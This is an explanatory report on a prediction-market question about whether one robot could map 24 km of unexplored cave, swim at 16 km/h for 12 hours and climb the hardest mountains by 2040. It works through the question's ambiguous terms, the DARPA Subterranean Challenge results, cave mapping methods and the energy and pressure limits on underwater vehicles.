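# Forecasting when one robot could map caves, swim the deep ocean and climb the highest mountains

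## What would the robot have to do?

Engineers have long sent robots into places where people can work only at great risk or not at all. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2023) mentions cleaning up nuclear reactors and exploring Mars, and describes most robot work as dull, dirty or dangerous. Robots for such places usually have a body and control system suited to one kind of terrain. A general-purpose robot, which could do many kinds of physical task, is a separate and more distant goal.

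Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has turned a demanding version of that aim into a forecasting question. On Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, he asked whether a robot will show exceptional speed and performance in cave exploration, ocean swimming and mountain climbing before 1 January 2040. *Will a robot demonstrate exceptional speed, versatility, and performance in extreme environments* lists sixteen requirements, and the robot has to satisfy Barnett in all three domains. A combined benchmark is a set of tests like this one, which spans several physical domains and requires a robot to pass every part. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Barnett wrote that he did not expect robots to replace 10% of current manual labour by 2030.

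### The terms of the bet

In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction market FAQ* compares it to a stock market for beliefs about the future. Suppose a share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and it sells for $0.50. A trader who thinks the true chance is 60% expects to gain $0.10 on each share, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Manifold explains to its users that this is why they can read the price as a probability. Its traders use a play currency that they cannot convert to cash. In December 2025, their price for Barnett's question was 65%.

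Resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine whether a question resolves as yes or no. Traders win or lose by these conditions even if the question's title suggests something different, so a forecast has to start from them.

Autonomy means perceiving, deciding and acting without a person in control during the task, while teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance. Many machines fall between the two, and some industrial robots have no autonomy. SemiAnalysis' *Robotics levels of autonomy* places at its lowest level machines that cannot perceive and react to their surroundings, so people must arrange the surroundings to suit them. A recent ascent shows why the distinction between autonomy and teleoperation matters for a bet. ExplorersWeb's *Pemba, a Climbing Robot, Summits Chimborazo and Wants To Go To Everest* describes a 35 kg humanoid that reached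 the 6,263 m top of an Ecuadorian volcano. It walked by itself on slopes of less than 30 degrees, and a human team helped or carried it on steeper ground.

The last term is specific energy, the energy a battery stores per kilogram, measured in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). For lithium-ion, 250 Wh/kg is a convenient working figure. It is about right for a good cell but optimistic for a finished pack, which usually stores less per kilogram because of the added weight of its casing, wiring and cooling. At 250 Wh/kg, a 10 kg battery holds 2,500 Wh. It could supply roughly 208 watts for 12 hours, 52 watts for 48 hours, or 7.4 watts for 14 days, all durations that appear in Barnett's criteria. One LED bulb draws about 7.4 watts.

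### The sixteen requirements

The table gives Barnett's requirements in metric units, with his own numbering. The last column shows where he explicitly demands autonomy.

| Domain | No. | What the robot must do | Autonomy explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caves | 1a | Get through passages under 45 cm wide, vertical shafts over 152 m deep and flooded sections over 0.8 km long | No |
| | 1b | Map an unexplored cave system of at least 24 km within 96 hours | No |
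| | 1c | Go up and down shafts at more than 1.2 m/s, as part of proficiency in caving techniques | No |
| | 1d | Withstand high humidity, soaking and temperatures from −5 to 45 °C | No |
| | 1e | Work in complete darkness for at least 14 days without significant loss of performance | Yes |
| | 1f | Endure sharp, abrasive surfaces and stay intact and working | No |
| Ocean | 2a | Swim at 16.1 km/h or more for 12 hours | No |
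| | 2b | Navigate open ocean, underwater caves deeper than 152 m and coral reefs with gaps under 0.9 m | No |
| | 2c | Dive to at least 1,500 m and withstand the pressure | No |
| | 2d | Resist currents over 4 knots (7.4 km/h), waves over 9.1 m and water from −5 to 45 °C | No |
| | 2e | Use underwater propulsion that is at least 85% efficient | No |
| | 2f | Work in low visibility for at least 48 hours without significant loss of performance | Yes |
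| Mountains | 3a | Scale a representative set of famously hard mountains and rock formations, as in Barnett's separate climbing question | Through the climbing question |
| | 3b | Climb at three times the average human speed or faster "in all conditions" | No |
| | 3c | Navigate and climb varied terrain, adapt to the weather and use suitable techniques and equipment | Yes |
| | 3d | Function above 8,000 m for at least 14 days without significant loss of performance | No |

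To map 24 km in 96 hours, the robot would have to average 250 m of new cave an hour. At 1.2 m/s, it would climb a 152 m shaft in just over two minutes. In twelve hours at 16.1 km/h, it would travel 193 km. Barnett also wants a public report on the robot's design, its capabilities, its measured performance and the difficulties it met in each environment.

Requirement 3a brings in far more than its one line in the table suggests. It points to Manifold's *Will a robot autonomously climb a set of challenging mountains*, where Barnett asks for a robot that climbs fully autonomously and names three categories of ascent. The robot must complete at least one climb from each:

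- an alpine route that mixes rock and ice, such as the north face of the Eiger in Switzerland or the Cassin Ridge on Denali in Alaska;
- a very high peak, such as Everest or K2;
- a technical rock formation, such as El Capitan in California or the Trango Towers in Pakistan.

Besides reaching the summit, the robot has to cope with vertical and overhanging ground, loose rock, ice, snow slopes and glaciers, either during the climb or at another time. Barnett also requires it to handle winds above 97 km/h, heavy rain and snowfall, poor visibility, altitudes above 8,000 m and temperatures from −40 to 38 °C. It must be able to jam (wedge a limb into a crack), stem (brace itself between opposing surfaces) and dry-tool (use ice axes on bare rock). It must also use ropes, carabiners and crampons, place its own anchors and protection, and belay (manage the rope that would hold a falling climber). Two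 independent organisations with relevant expertise have to validate the performance, and the findings must appear in a peer-reviewed journal or a relevant media outlet.

It is unclear how much of this carries over into the combined benchmark, because 3a refers to the set of mountains "as outlined" in the climbing question. That phrase could cover only the three categories, or it could also cover the winds, the rope work and the two validators. Autonomy probably carries over either way, because Barnett put it in the climbing question's central sentence and repeats it in 3c. The two validators probably do not, because the combined question has its own, looser documentation clause.

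Barnett never mentions autonomy in the other twelve requirements. Read literally, they would let a person steer the robot through the 24 km cave survey or the 12-hour swim, provided that the same robot could also work alone for 14 days in the dark and for 48 hours in murky water. He was more careful in Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, where the robot may fail at most 5% of the time and any error that a human must step in to fix counts as a failure. One trader there argued that a robot under a human operator could already do nearly all the listed chores, and that software was the only bottleneck. If that trader is even roughly right about housework, whether a question allows teleoperation greatly affects its odds.

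### What counts as "a robot"

Barnett writes of "a robot" throughout, and his introduction describes the challenge as building one that outperforms humans across a wide range of environments. This most naturally means a single machine. A fleet of three specialized robots under one brand name would not qualify on that reading, although a determined advocate could call the fleet a robotic system. Two units of the same model, one sent to the Himalaya and the other to the Pacific, would be harder to exclude, because the public report that Barnett requires concerns a design, which both units would share.

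Reconfigurable machines are even harder to judge. Howard and Martin (2021), in *This DyRET robot can rearrange its body to walk in new environments*, describe a four-legged robot that adjusts its body as it sees new ground ahead, using a machine-learning model to predict the best shape for the terrain. DyRET is clearly still the same robot after these adjustments. But technicians could also replace its legs with a propeller and a pressure hull, and keep swapping parts until only the computer remained. Barnett gives no rule for when such changes make it a different robot. He could have written one, as he did for legs in the Manifold question *Will a four-legged robot run faster than a cheetah*, which defines a leg as an independently powered, articulated limb that makes contact with the ground, and forbids propulsion by wheels.

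The same gap could allow a flying robot to qualify. A commenter on the combined question said that drones would have no trouble with these tasks and that a robot does better to stay off the ground entirely. The climbing question mostly rules out drones, because they do not jam, stem or belay. In caves, a small drone that flies up a shaft at 1.2 m/s meets the speed in 1c, but whether flying shows "proficiency in speleological techniques" is open to interpretation.

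Another trader thought the feats might all be possible but did not see what anyone would gain from building one robot for them when specialized robots could do the work. A trader on the household question argued that developers will not design robots to meet the question's criteria, so a robot that happens to meet them may have to be more capable than they require. This problem is worse with sixteen requirements, and somebody would also have to pay for tests that no customer had asked for.

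### Charging, testing and timing

None of the three long-duration requirements rules out recharging. The robot must "operate autonomously" for 14 days in a cave, which seems to exclude a person bringing a fresh battery, but not obviously a charging dock that the robot finds by itself or batteries that it cached on an earlier trip. Barnett does not mention autonomy for the 14 days above 8,000 m, so a support team might change the batteries at a high camp, and solar panels might supply some of the power. Without resupply, the robot with a 10 kg battery can average only 7.4 watts for everything, including movement and computing. With a dock, it could use a full charge every few hours. Only the 12-hour swim leaves little room for recharging, since Barnett asks for a sustained speed.

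He also asks that someone "publicly and credibly" demonstrate the robot's "clear ability", which a developer could do through separate tests. One expedition could establish the depth rating, another the speed, and a laboratory the temperature range. Some division is unavoidable, because ordinary seawater freezes at about −2 °C and a test in liquid at −5 °C would need a tank of stronger brine. It is less clear whether a robot would qualify if it were set up differently for each test, say with a streamlined shell for the swim and without it for the reef. Barnett also doesn't say how many successes establish an ability, though one may be enough.

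Other challenges define this more precisely. For the cheetah question, Barnett requires an average speed over at least 500 m of natural terrain, timed from the robot's first movement. He accepts video as one form of proof, but it must show the entire run. Holson's *Humanoid robot olympics*, a list of manual tasks for robots, requires autonomous completion in at most ten times the time Holson took, shown in real-time video without cuts. Such rules exist because a good demonstration can mislead. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* warns that a robot may appear to have mastered a task in a demonstration and still be unreliable in use. *Programme thesis robot locomotion*, from the British public research agency ARIA, notes that a robot that can do a backflip may be unable to carry loads over rough ground for a whole shift without overheating, falling or breaking. On a lenient reading of "ability",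 a brief demonstration would satisfy Barnett's question, at least for the requirements that specify no duration.

The vaguest threshold is the climbing speed in 3b. "Average human" could mean the average person, who cannot climb El Capitan at all, or the average among people who complete the route. Even the second reading leaves open which hours count. Suppose a typical party takes four days and climbs for ten hours a day. To be three times as fast, the robot would have to finish in 32 hours if the nights count, or in 13 hours and 20 minutes if only the climbing hours do. "In all conditions" is also hard to apply, because most human parties stay in their tents in a 97 km/h wind, which leaves no useful human speed to compare with. A sensible judge would probably compare times on the same route in weather that people climb in, and check separately whether the robot can keep moving in a storm.

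Several smaller measurements have the same defect:

- An efficiency of 85% might refer to the electric motor, to the propeller (the useful thrust power divided by the power in the shaft) or to the whole chain from battery to forward motion. The whole-chain figure is always the lowest, because the losses multiply.
- A cave "spanning" 24 km might have 24 km of passage, which can lie folded beneath a fairly small area, or might stretch 24 km from end to end. The first is the usual way to state a cave's length. Since the cave must also be unexplored, nobody can confirm in advance that it is long enough.
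- Barnett sets no accuracy for the map, and he does not define "significant" loss of performance.

### Who settles the doubtful cases

Barnett will decide at his own discretion, "possibly in consultation with experts", and says he may provide clarifications. When a creator clarifies a point in the comments, Manifold can attach a dated summary to the question. Copies of the combined question from December 2025 and of the climbing question from May 2026 have no such summary, so the doubts about fleets, charging and average speed were still open at those dates.

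This latitude is part of the site's design. Manifold's founders, James, Stephen and Austin, said that letting creators decide outcomes was one of the things that set it apart from older markets, which concentrate on objective criteria. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that prove too vague. Moderators can correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but Manifold tells them to leave a poor one alone if the creator can defend it. This question is worded so loosely that Barnett could defend either answer for a wide range of machines. For example, one robot design might pass all sixteen tests over five years, but with a charging dock in the cave and a change of shell for the ocean. Traders therefore have to predict Barnett's judgment as well as the progress of robotics.

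It also has to cover the creator's absence, because 2040 is a long way off. Manifold's moderators treat a creator as inactive after two weeks without a bet, a comment or a new market. If the criteria seem to have been met, but their meaning is disputed and the creator does not respond, three moderators must agree on an answer. If they can't, they cancel the market and return the traders' play money.

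## How close are robots to mapping an unexplored cave system?

Barnett's most demanding cave requirement, 1b, is that the robot must map at least 24 km of unexplored cave within 96 hours. Satellite signals do not reach underground, so the robot has to work out its position from its own sensors while it builds the map. Roboticists call this simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The two tasks depend on each other, so a robot that misjudges its position draws the next stretch of wall in the wrong place and then uses that wall to judge its position again.

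### Building a map in the dark

Cave robots usually combine lidar, cameras and an inertial measurement unit. A lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to hundreds of thousands of points on the rock every second, and it works in the dark. Cameras help the robot recognise places and objects, but only where there is light. An inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation fast enough to follow every jolt, but the error in a position calculated from it alone soon becomes large.

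SLAM software merges these readings. One of the best-tested systems is Wildcat, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, which Ramezani, Khosoussi and colleagues (2022), in *Wildcat*, describe step by step. The software starts from the inertial readings and makes a rough guess at the robot's path over a short window of time. It uses that guess to place the laser points in space, groups neighbouring points and fits a small flat patch to each group. The lidar sees the same piece of wall at several moments, so if the guessed path is slightly wrong, the patches from those moments do not line up. Wildcat then adjusts the path to make one total as small as possible:

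total error = disagreement with the inertial readings + misalignment of the matched patches

It moves the patches to fit the new path, matches them again and repeats this a fixed number of times before the window slides forward. The adjustment also corrects for the robot's movement while the lidar turns, which would otherwise make a straight wall appear bent.

Estimating movement bit by bit in this way is called odometry, and its small errors add up to drift. If the robot's heading is wrong by one degree, its estimated position is 1.7 m off to one side after 100 m and 17 m off after a kilometre. The main remedy is loop closure. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the software matches the old and new views, measures how far the estimate has drifted and spreads the correction over the whole route.

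In *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021) measured how much these corrections help by comparing a CSIRO robot's map of a mine with a professional survey at a point 215 m from the start. With odometry alone, the error was 0.63% of the distance travelled. The corrections that the robot made as it went reduced this to 0.22%, and further processing offline reduced it to 0.025%. If the errors grew in proportion to distance, they would be about 150 m, 53 m and 6 m over 24 km. This extrapolation is crude because drift depends heavily on the shape of the passages and on how often the robot can close a loop. Barnett sets no accuracy requirement, so even the worst of these maps might satisfy him, although an error of 150 m could easily make two separate passages appear to cross.

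The robot also needs a rule for where to go next. Most systems look for frontiers, the boundaries between space the robot has seen to be empty and space it has not seen. The software estimates how much new ground each frontier would open up and how long it would take to reach, then uses both estimates to choose one. When several CSIRO robots worked together, they bid against each other for frontiers. Large frontiers had priority, so the robots tended to follow the main passage first and explore the side passages later.

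### The Subterranean Challenge

The best-measured test of these methods dates from September 2021, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition, in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. Eight teams each had 60 minutes to send robots through a course of tunnels, mock subway rooms and artificial cave passages. The robots had to find 40 objects, including mannequins, backpacks and mobile phones, and teams earned a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within 5 m. No person could enter the course, and a single human supervisor commanded each fleet. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues, 2022) gives the course length as 880 m. DARPA had told the teams to expect 65% of the course to have a cross-section of less than 5 m² (a square about 2.2 m on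 each side).

No team found more than 23 of the 40 objects. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) recount in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that their international team tied with CSIRO at 23 and won because it had reported its last object earlier. Four walking robots did nearly all of CERBERUS's work and covered 1,738 m between them. The team also launched a drone with 18 minutes left, but it flew up towards the roof of the starting area and a safety pilot had to land it.

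DARPA scored the maps separately, by comparing the points in each team's map with its own survey of the course. Coverage was the share of surveyed points that had a correctly mapped point within 1 m. MARBLE, a team led from the University of Colorado, came third with 18 objects. In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) report that MARBLE's four robots mapped nearly 50% of the course. According to Ramezani and colleagues, DARPA credited CSIRO's four robots with 91% coverage and 0% deviation, which means that practically no point in their map was more than 1 m out.

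The robots were less dependable than these maps make them look. One of MARBLE's wheeled robots had a hardware failure after 37 minutes, probably because vibration had shaken its computer. Three minutes later, a four-legged Spot slipped on slick rock and fell. The fall also disrupted its position estimate, which added a long, winding corridor that did not exist to the team's map. By the end of the hour, the four robots had done about three hours of useful work in total, and two were out of action.

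Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, brought eight robots. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) lists what happened to each in a 30-minute practice run two days before the end of the event. Three never entered the course. Of the other five, one fell, two got stuck and two were still working at the finish. The one that fell had gone out of radio range with 22 messages unsent, and another robot had to walk up to it to collect ten of them. This was still CoSTAR's best run of the event. In the scored run the next day, faults in the robots' locomotion systems held the team to 13 objects and fifth place. Agha and colleagues blame the pandemic, which had kept them away from their laboratory and left the hardware poorly integrated.

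### How much the supervisors did

These fleets were highly autonomous by the standards of 2021, but people still helped at important moments. MARBLE's supervisor took direct control of a robot five times after launch, for 18 minutes in all. In two of these interventions, he steered one robot through a narrow cave corridor and another through fog, and eight of the team's 18 points followed. He stepped in both times because he judged that the ground beyond was worth reaching and that the robot was unlikely to get there soon by itself, although the software had not failed outright.

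Barnett's wording may allow this sort of help, but it would often be unavailable in a long cave. Radio waves fade quickly around corners in rock, and the teams had to drop relays behind their robots to stay in touch over a few hundred metres. CERBERUS let its robots explore beyond radio range for only 5 to 13 minutes at a time before they turned back to report. Even if the return took as long as the trip out, no robot was due to be out of contact for more than about 26 minutes. A robot several kilometres into an unknown cave would need a very long chain of relays or have to operate alone for hours or days.

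### The pace of the survey

Barnett's target requires one robot to average 250 m an hour. MARBLE's fleet covered nearly half of an 880 m course, or about 440 m in an hour, and CSIRO's covered 91%, or about 800 m. Both fleets were faster than the target, but each had four robots. Divided equally, their coverage was about 110 m an hour per robot for MARBLE and 200 m for CSIRO, both below the target.

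An equal share probably understates what one good robot could do, because robots in a fleet start at different times and cover some of the same ground. The distances individual robots travelled are another guide. Besides the figures above, *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) gives distances for Explorer, the team that finished fourth in the final.

| Robot | Event | Distance travelled | Time | Average pace | Source |
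|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS, walking | Final, 2021 | 687 m | 60 min | 687 m/h | Tranzatto and colleagues |
| Explorer, best of four | Final, 2021 | 597 m | 38 min | About 940 m/h | *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* |
| CoSTAR, walking | Practice run, 2021 | 584 m | 30 min at most | At least 1,170 m/h | Agha and colleagues |
| CSIRO, tracked | Urban round, 2020 | 1,337 m | 60 min at most | At least 1,340 m/h | Hudson and colleagues |

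A robot travels farther than the length of new passage it maps, because it has to walk back out of every dead end it enters. In a cave made up entirely of dead-end branches, it would cover each metre twice, or 48 km in total. That works out at 500 m an hour, if the robot finishes each branch before starting the next and never goes back to recharge or report. All four robots in the table moved faster than this. The CERBERUS robot did so even though it operated for only 69% of its hour on the course.

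Robots have already reached the required pace, but only for about an hour at a time. The failures suggest that sustaining it for four days will be harder than reaching it. MARBLE lost two robots in about three robot-hours, while a single robot would have to work for 96 hours. It would also need a lot of energy, although charging stops might be allowed.

The comparison is rough in other ways. Coverage counts points on surfaces, so a large cavern contributes far more than a crawlway of the same length, and a robot that maps half of the points may not have mapped half of the passages. A lidar can also map a straight tunnel from one end without the robot entering it, which is seldom possible in a twisting cave. Every part of the Louisville course was fairly close to the entrance, yet the busiest CERBERUS robot still spent about a quarter of its autonomous working time moving from explored areas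 to new ones. In a cave with 24 km of passage, the next unexplored branch could be kilometres away.

To match Barnett's pace, the robot would have to record six kilometres a day for four days, far faster than human surveyors usually work. A small party with handheld laser instruments usually records about a kilometre of new passage on a good day, and difficult ground can cut that to about a hundred metres. But cavers stop to sketch the passage and note its features, whereas a robot collects its measurements as it walks.

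### Natural caves

The Challenge never included an official round in a natural cave. DARPA planned one for August 2020 but cancelled it because of the pandemic. The teams also practised mostly in mines, tunnels and buildings. CERBERUS lists 86 days of field trials, only two of them at sites it classes purely as caves.

Some teams also ran tests in caves. CoSTAR sent a single robot into a lava tube, a tunnel formed by flowing lava, where it covered 400 m and found all five hidden objects. This is a better precedent for Barnett's question than the Louisville final, because it involved one robot in a real cave, but 24 km is 60 times as far. CSIRO took its fleet to a limestone cave at Chillagoe in Queensland. Hudson and colleagues say the robots explored most of the terrain that a ground vehicle could reasonably cover, with the supervisor stepping in when one got stuck. They found that their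 tracked robots could cross more terrain than the software recognised as crossable. Better software for judging terrain would therefore have extended the survey in rough passages, even with the same robots.

More recent work has moved further into natural caves, though mostly over short distances. In 2023, a European team tested three rovers at a lava cave on Lanzarote to rehearse exploring caves on the Moon or Mars, and published the results in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The rovers mapped the ground around a skylight, a hole in the cave's roof, and dropped a package of sensors through it. One rover lowered another into the cave on a tether, which the second rover then explored. The trial combined several steps, including the descent, that earlier teams had mostly tested separately. It again relied on several machines, one of which stayed at the surface to hold the tether.

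In *CAVERS*, Franchini, Rodríguez-Martínez and colleagues (2026) show most clearly the limits of sensing in a wet limestone cave. They collected data in two rooms of the Cueva de la Victoria, near Málaga in Spain, one about 30 m long and the other about 50 m. They carried the sensors by hand and also mounted them on a wheeled rover that a person drove by remote control. In the first room, ten infrared cameras tracked the sensors' true position to within about 5 mm. They then ran seven existing SLAM and odometry programs on the recordings and compared the results for three of the routes.

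The lidar programs were off by an average of 0.09 to 0.24 m. Those using ordinary, depth or thermal cameras were off by 0.25 to 5.5 m when they worked. One of them lost track of its position on two of the three routes and never recovered it. Fast turns and vibration on the rover blurred the images, and a slight movement of the headlamp could change the lighting abruptly. Where the lamp shone directly on wet, reflective rock, the depth camera sometimes returned no distance.

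Franchini and colleagues argue that mines and tunnels are a poor guide to natural limestone caves, which have irregular shapes, tight and vertical passages, many branches and wet surfaces. Their results suggest that mines and tunnels are a worse guide to movement than to lidar mapping. They attribute the lidar's accuracy partly to the many distinctive shapes in the cave walls, whereas Hudson and colleagues had trouble in large mine corridors because the walls had so few. An irregular cave may therefore be easier to map than a smooth tunnel, as long as the robot can get through it. However, the cave results come from only two rooms, neither of which had dust or thick fog. Petrlík and colleagues note that droplets can form in humid cave air and corrupt both laser measurements and camera images.

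Franchini and colleagues also cite a survey of a lava tube on Mount Etna in which a four-legged robot carried the lidar. They caution that lava tubes are fairly regular and resemble tunnels, so methods that work there may not work in limestone caves. Barnett does not say what kind of cave the robot must map for the bet, so a long, gently sloping lava tube would be a sensible choice for a developer trying to meet the 24 km target, provided nobody had explored it.

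Large maps can also overload the computers and memory that robots carry. *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* still describes reliable and efficient operation in large underground spaces as an open challenge, mainly because of these limits. In 2021, CERBERUS had a program that merged and corrected the maps from all its robots, but as the map grew, the corrections took so long that the supervisor went back to each robot's own uncorrected estimate. CoSTAR's later software saves memory by keeping only the part of the map around the robot ready for use in odometry. Computers will improve by 2040, and a robot can store old sections of map and work on them during stops, so map size seems a less serious obstacle than the falls and breakdowns.

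### Tight passages, shafts and flooded sections

Barnett also requires the robot to get through passages less than 45 cm wide, but the robots in the Challenge needed much wider ones. Hudson and colleagues tested the narrowest gap that each of their machines could reliably get through by itself. Two small tracked robots, 46 and 51 cm wide, did best, with a gap of 75 cm. The large tracked robot needed 1 m, and the drone needed 2 m. Before the final, the CERBERUS team adjusted its software to plan routes through openings of 1 m by 1 m, which the team considered extremely narrow.

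The robot needs the 29 cm between 46 and 75 cm as a margin for errors in steering and mapping. With the same margin, a future robot could be only about 16 cm wide to fit through a 45 cm gap. The software adds to the problem. CERBERUS planned its routes using cells 20 cm across, so a 45 cm gap was little more than two cells wide. One of CoSTAR's drones rejected any path that came within 60 cm of an obstacle, which ruled out every gap narrower than 1.2 m. MARBLE's robots stayed out of several low or narrow parts of the course because the team had deliberately overstated the robots' height and width. Finer maps and smaller margins would help, and MARBLE suggested that its Spots could also have crouched. But a human caver gets through a squeeze by lying down, turning sideways and pushing against the rock, while these planners treat any contact between the robot's body and the rock as a collision.

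Vertical shafts are mainly a problem of rigging and control, because lifting the robot takes little energy. A winch raising a 35 kg robot at 1.2 m/s has to supply about 410 watts before losses (35 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 1.2 m/s), less than many kitchen appliances use. Over a 152 m shaft, the lift uses 14.5 Wh, or roughly 0.6% of the energy in a 10 kg battery of the kind described earlier. Even if half of the energy were lost, the battery could power many such climbs.

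The robot must first get a rope into place, though. At the top of a shaft, it has to find sound rock, fix an anchor, keep the rope away from sharp edges and lower itself without dislodging loose stones. The Lanzarote rovers avoided part of this because one of them served as the anchor. A robot that arrives at the bottom of an unexplored shaft has no rope above it, so it has to climb the rock or fly.

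The required speed is modest for a drone. CoSTAR's Shafter, a 3.5 kg drone designed to ride on the back of a Spot, could fly for up to eight minutes with its full set of sensors. At 1.2 m/s, it would need a little over four minutes to go up and down a 152 m shaft, leaving some time to look around at the top. In an earlier round of the Challenge, CSIRO used tracked robots to carry drones to shafts, which the drones then explored. Steep flight is still difficult for some drones. CoSTAR had to keep another of its drones from climbing or descending at steep angles because its lidar had too limited a view above and below. Using a drone carried by a walking robot also raises the question of what Barnett means by "a robot" again, since the walker would stay at the foot of the shaft while the drone completed the test.

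Flooded passages need a different kind of robot. Water absorbs the infrared light that most lidars use, so an underwater robot maps with sonar, which times echoes of sound. It also has to control its buoyancy and avoid stirring up silt, and it cannot surface if something goes wrong. Sunfish, a small, untethered autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) from the Texan company Stone Aerospace, has explored and mapped flooded cave passages in Florida without a pilot. At a cautious 0.3 m/s, an AUV would swim the 0.8 km of flooded passage that Barnett specifies in about 45 minutes, so neither speed nor endurance looks like a fundamental barrier.

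Most long caves have both dry and flooded sections, but Sunfish cannot walk and the walking robots from Louisville cannot swim. A robot that met a flooded section partway through its survey would have to seal its joints, switch from lidar to sonar and keep its position estimate through the change. Its parts for swimming and rope climbing would also have to fit through the 45 cm squeeze.

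## How close are robots to fast, long and deep swimming?

An AUV can move slowly through a flooded cave, at 0.3 m/s, but Barnett requires the robot to swim about 15 times as fast in the ocean. It must keep up 16.1 km/h (4.47 m/s, or 8.7 knots) for 12 hours, covering 193 km. Existing AUVs already dive far deeper than he requires, and several can run for days. Speed is harder because it takes a great deal of energy. A bigger battery would supply that energy but would need a bigger body, and the same robot must also fit through gaps in a coral reef.

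### Pressure at depth

Each layer of water carries the weight of all the water above it, so pressure rises steadily with depth:

pressure = density × gravity × depth

At a depth of 1,500 m, seawater with a density of about 1,025 kg/m³ exerts a pressure of about 15 megapascals (MPa), or 150 times the air pressure at sea level. A plate 10 cm square would bear a weight of about 15 tonnes.

Engineers have two main ways to protect a robot from this. One is a rigid pressure hull, usually a cylinder or sphere, which keeps the air around the electronics at normal pressure. The stress in the wall of a thin-walled cylinder equals the pressure times the radius divided by the wall's thickness, so a hull of the same width and material needs a wall about four times as thick at 6,000 m as at 1,500 m. The other is to fill a housing with oil, which barely compresses, and let the sea press on the oil through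 a flexible membrane. The pressure is then the same inside and outside, so the walls bear almost no load. This works well for motors and joints.

*Autosub Long Range 1500* (Phillips, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a British vehicle that uses both methods. It is 3.6 m long, weighs 750 kg and is rated to 1,500 m, the depth Barnett asks for. An aluminium hull 70 cm wide protects its batteries, and oil-filled actuators move its fins. The same team also operates a 6,000 m version, but the 1,500 m vehicle can carry 2.5 times as many batteries because its hull is lighter.

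Other AUVs have gone to the deepest parts of the ocean. On 8 May 2020, Russia's Vityaz-D recorded a depth of 10,028 m in the Mariana Trench, according to a Russian government research foundation (NOSI, *The Russian autonomous uninhabited underwater vehicle Vityaz reaches the bottom*, 2020). Six days later, China's Haidou-1 reached 10,907 m, according to Chinese state media (Cocia, 2020). Naval Technology's *Vityaz-D* says the Russian vehicle reached the ocean's deepest point, but the Chinese figure suggests that it landed in a shallower part of the trench. Both dives went more than six times as deep as Barnett requires. Robots can meet his depth requirement even if these official claims are wrong, because survey companies can buy a vehicle rated to 6,000 m (Kongsberg, *HUGIN 6000 datasheet*).

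### The energy cost of speed

At a steady speed, a swimming robot's thrust equals its drag, the resistance of the water. Drag depends on the density of the water (ρ), the robot's frontal area (A), its speed (v) and a drag coefficient (C_d), which is low for smooth, tapered shapes and high for blunt or irregular ones:

drag = ½ρC_dAv²

Power is force times speed, which adds another factor of v. The battery must supply more than this because the motor and propeller waste some of the energy, so the result has to be divided by their combined efficiency (η):

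P = ½ρC_dAv³/η

Suppose the robot has a frontal area of 0.1 m², the area of a circle about 36 cm across, and an efficiency of 70%. The table compares a streamlined body with one whose drag coefficient is 1, which is closer to that of a body with exposed limbs.

| | Streamlined body | Body with limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Drag coefficient | 0.15 | 1 |
| Drag at 4.47 m/s | 154 N | 1,020 N |
| Power from the battery | About 1 kW | 6.5 kW |
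| Energy for 12 hours | 12 kWh | 78 kWh |
| Battery at 250 Wh/kg | 47 kg | 314 kg |

The streamlined version looks feasible. At 2.5 m long, it would displace up to about 256 kg of water, so it could carry a 47 kg battery and still float. But that battery would outweigh the whole 35 kg robot that climbed Chimborazo. The 10 kg battery from the earlier examples would last about two and a half hours and take the streamlined robot 41 km. With exposed limbs, the robot would need a battery heavier than the water it displaces, so it would sink. Its designers would have to enlarge the body, which adds drag, or find a way to fold the limbs into a smooth shell.

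The value of 0.15 is realistic for a good hull. Phillips and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.05 for Autosub based on the vehicle's volume, equivalent to about 0.12 based on its frontal area. The table leaves out the hotel load, which is the power for computers, sensors and communications and does not depend on speed. At 50 watts, it would add only 0.6 kWh over the 12 hours. A robot that is lighter or heavier than water also needs some power to hold its depth.

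Power rises with the cube of speed, so a robot needs eight times the power to go twice as fast. Hydrus, a small commercial AUV from the Australian company Advanced Navigation, surveys at up to 1.5 knots, or 0.77 m/s. Barnett's speed is 5.8 times that, and reaching it with the same body and efficiency would take nearly 200 times the power. Epoch AI converts 1.5 knots to roughly 7 km/h, but the correct figure is 2.8 km/h. The error makes the gap look much smaller, because a Hydrus that surveyed at 7 km/h would need only about 12 times the power to match Barnett.

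### What current vehicles can do

Hydrus weighs 6.4 kg and has a 99 Wh battery, according to Advanced Navigation's *Hydrus Reference Manual* (2024). It comes in versions for depths of 300 m and 1,000 m. On a shallow survey it runs for up to two hours and covers up to 1.5 km, much less than the 5.5 km it would cover in that time at its top survey speed. For a dive to 1,000 m, the manual lists only 20 minutes and 250 m for the survey itself.

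The company had promised much more when Hydrus launched in April 2022. Robotics & Automation News (2022) gave its top speed as 4 knots, its range as 9 km and its depth rating as 3,000 m, and Advanced Navigation's brochure *Hydrus Micro-AUV* (2023) repeated those figures. The 2024 manual lists half the speed, a sixth of the range and a third of the depth. Manufacturers' figures for vehicles not yet proven at sea therefore deserve some scepticism.

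AUVs usually last 12 to 36 hours, according to Kongsberg's *In it for the long haul*. Epoch AI says high-endurance submarine drones typically last about two hours, which is true of Hydrus but not of AUVs in general. Kongsberg's *HUGIN 3000 datasheet* gives 27 to 32 hours at 3 knots for one survey vehicle, and the larger HUGIN 6000 lasts 65 to 76 hours at the same speed. A research vehicle in IMAS's *AUV Specifications* can cover 140 km in 24 hours.

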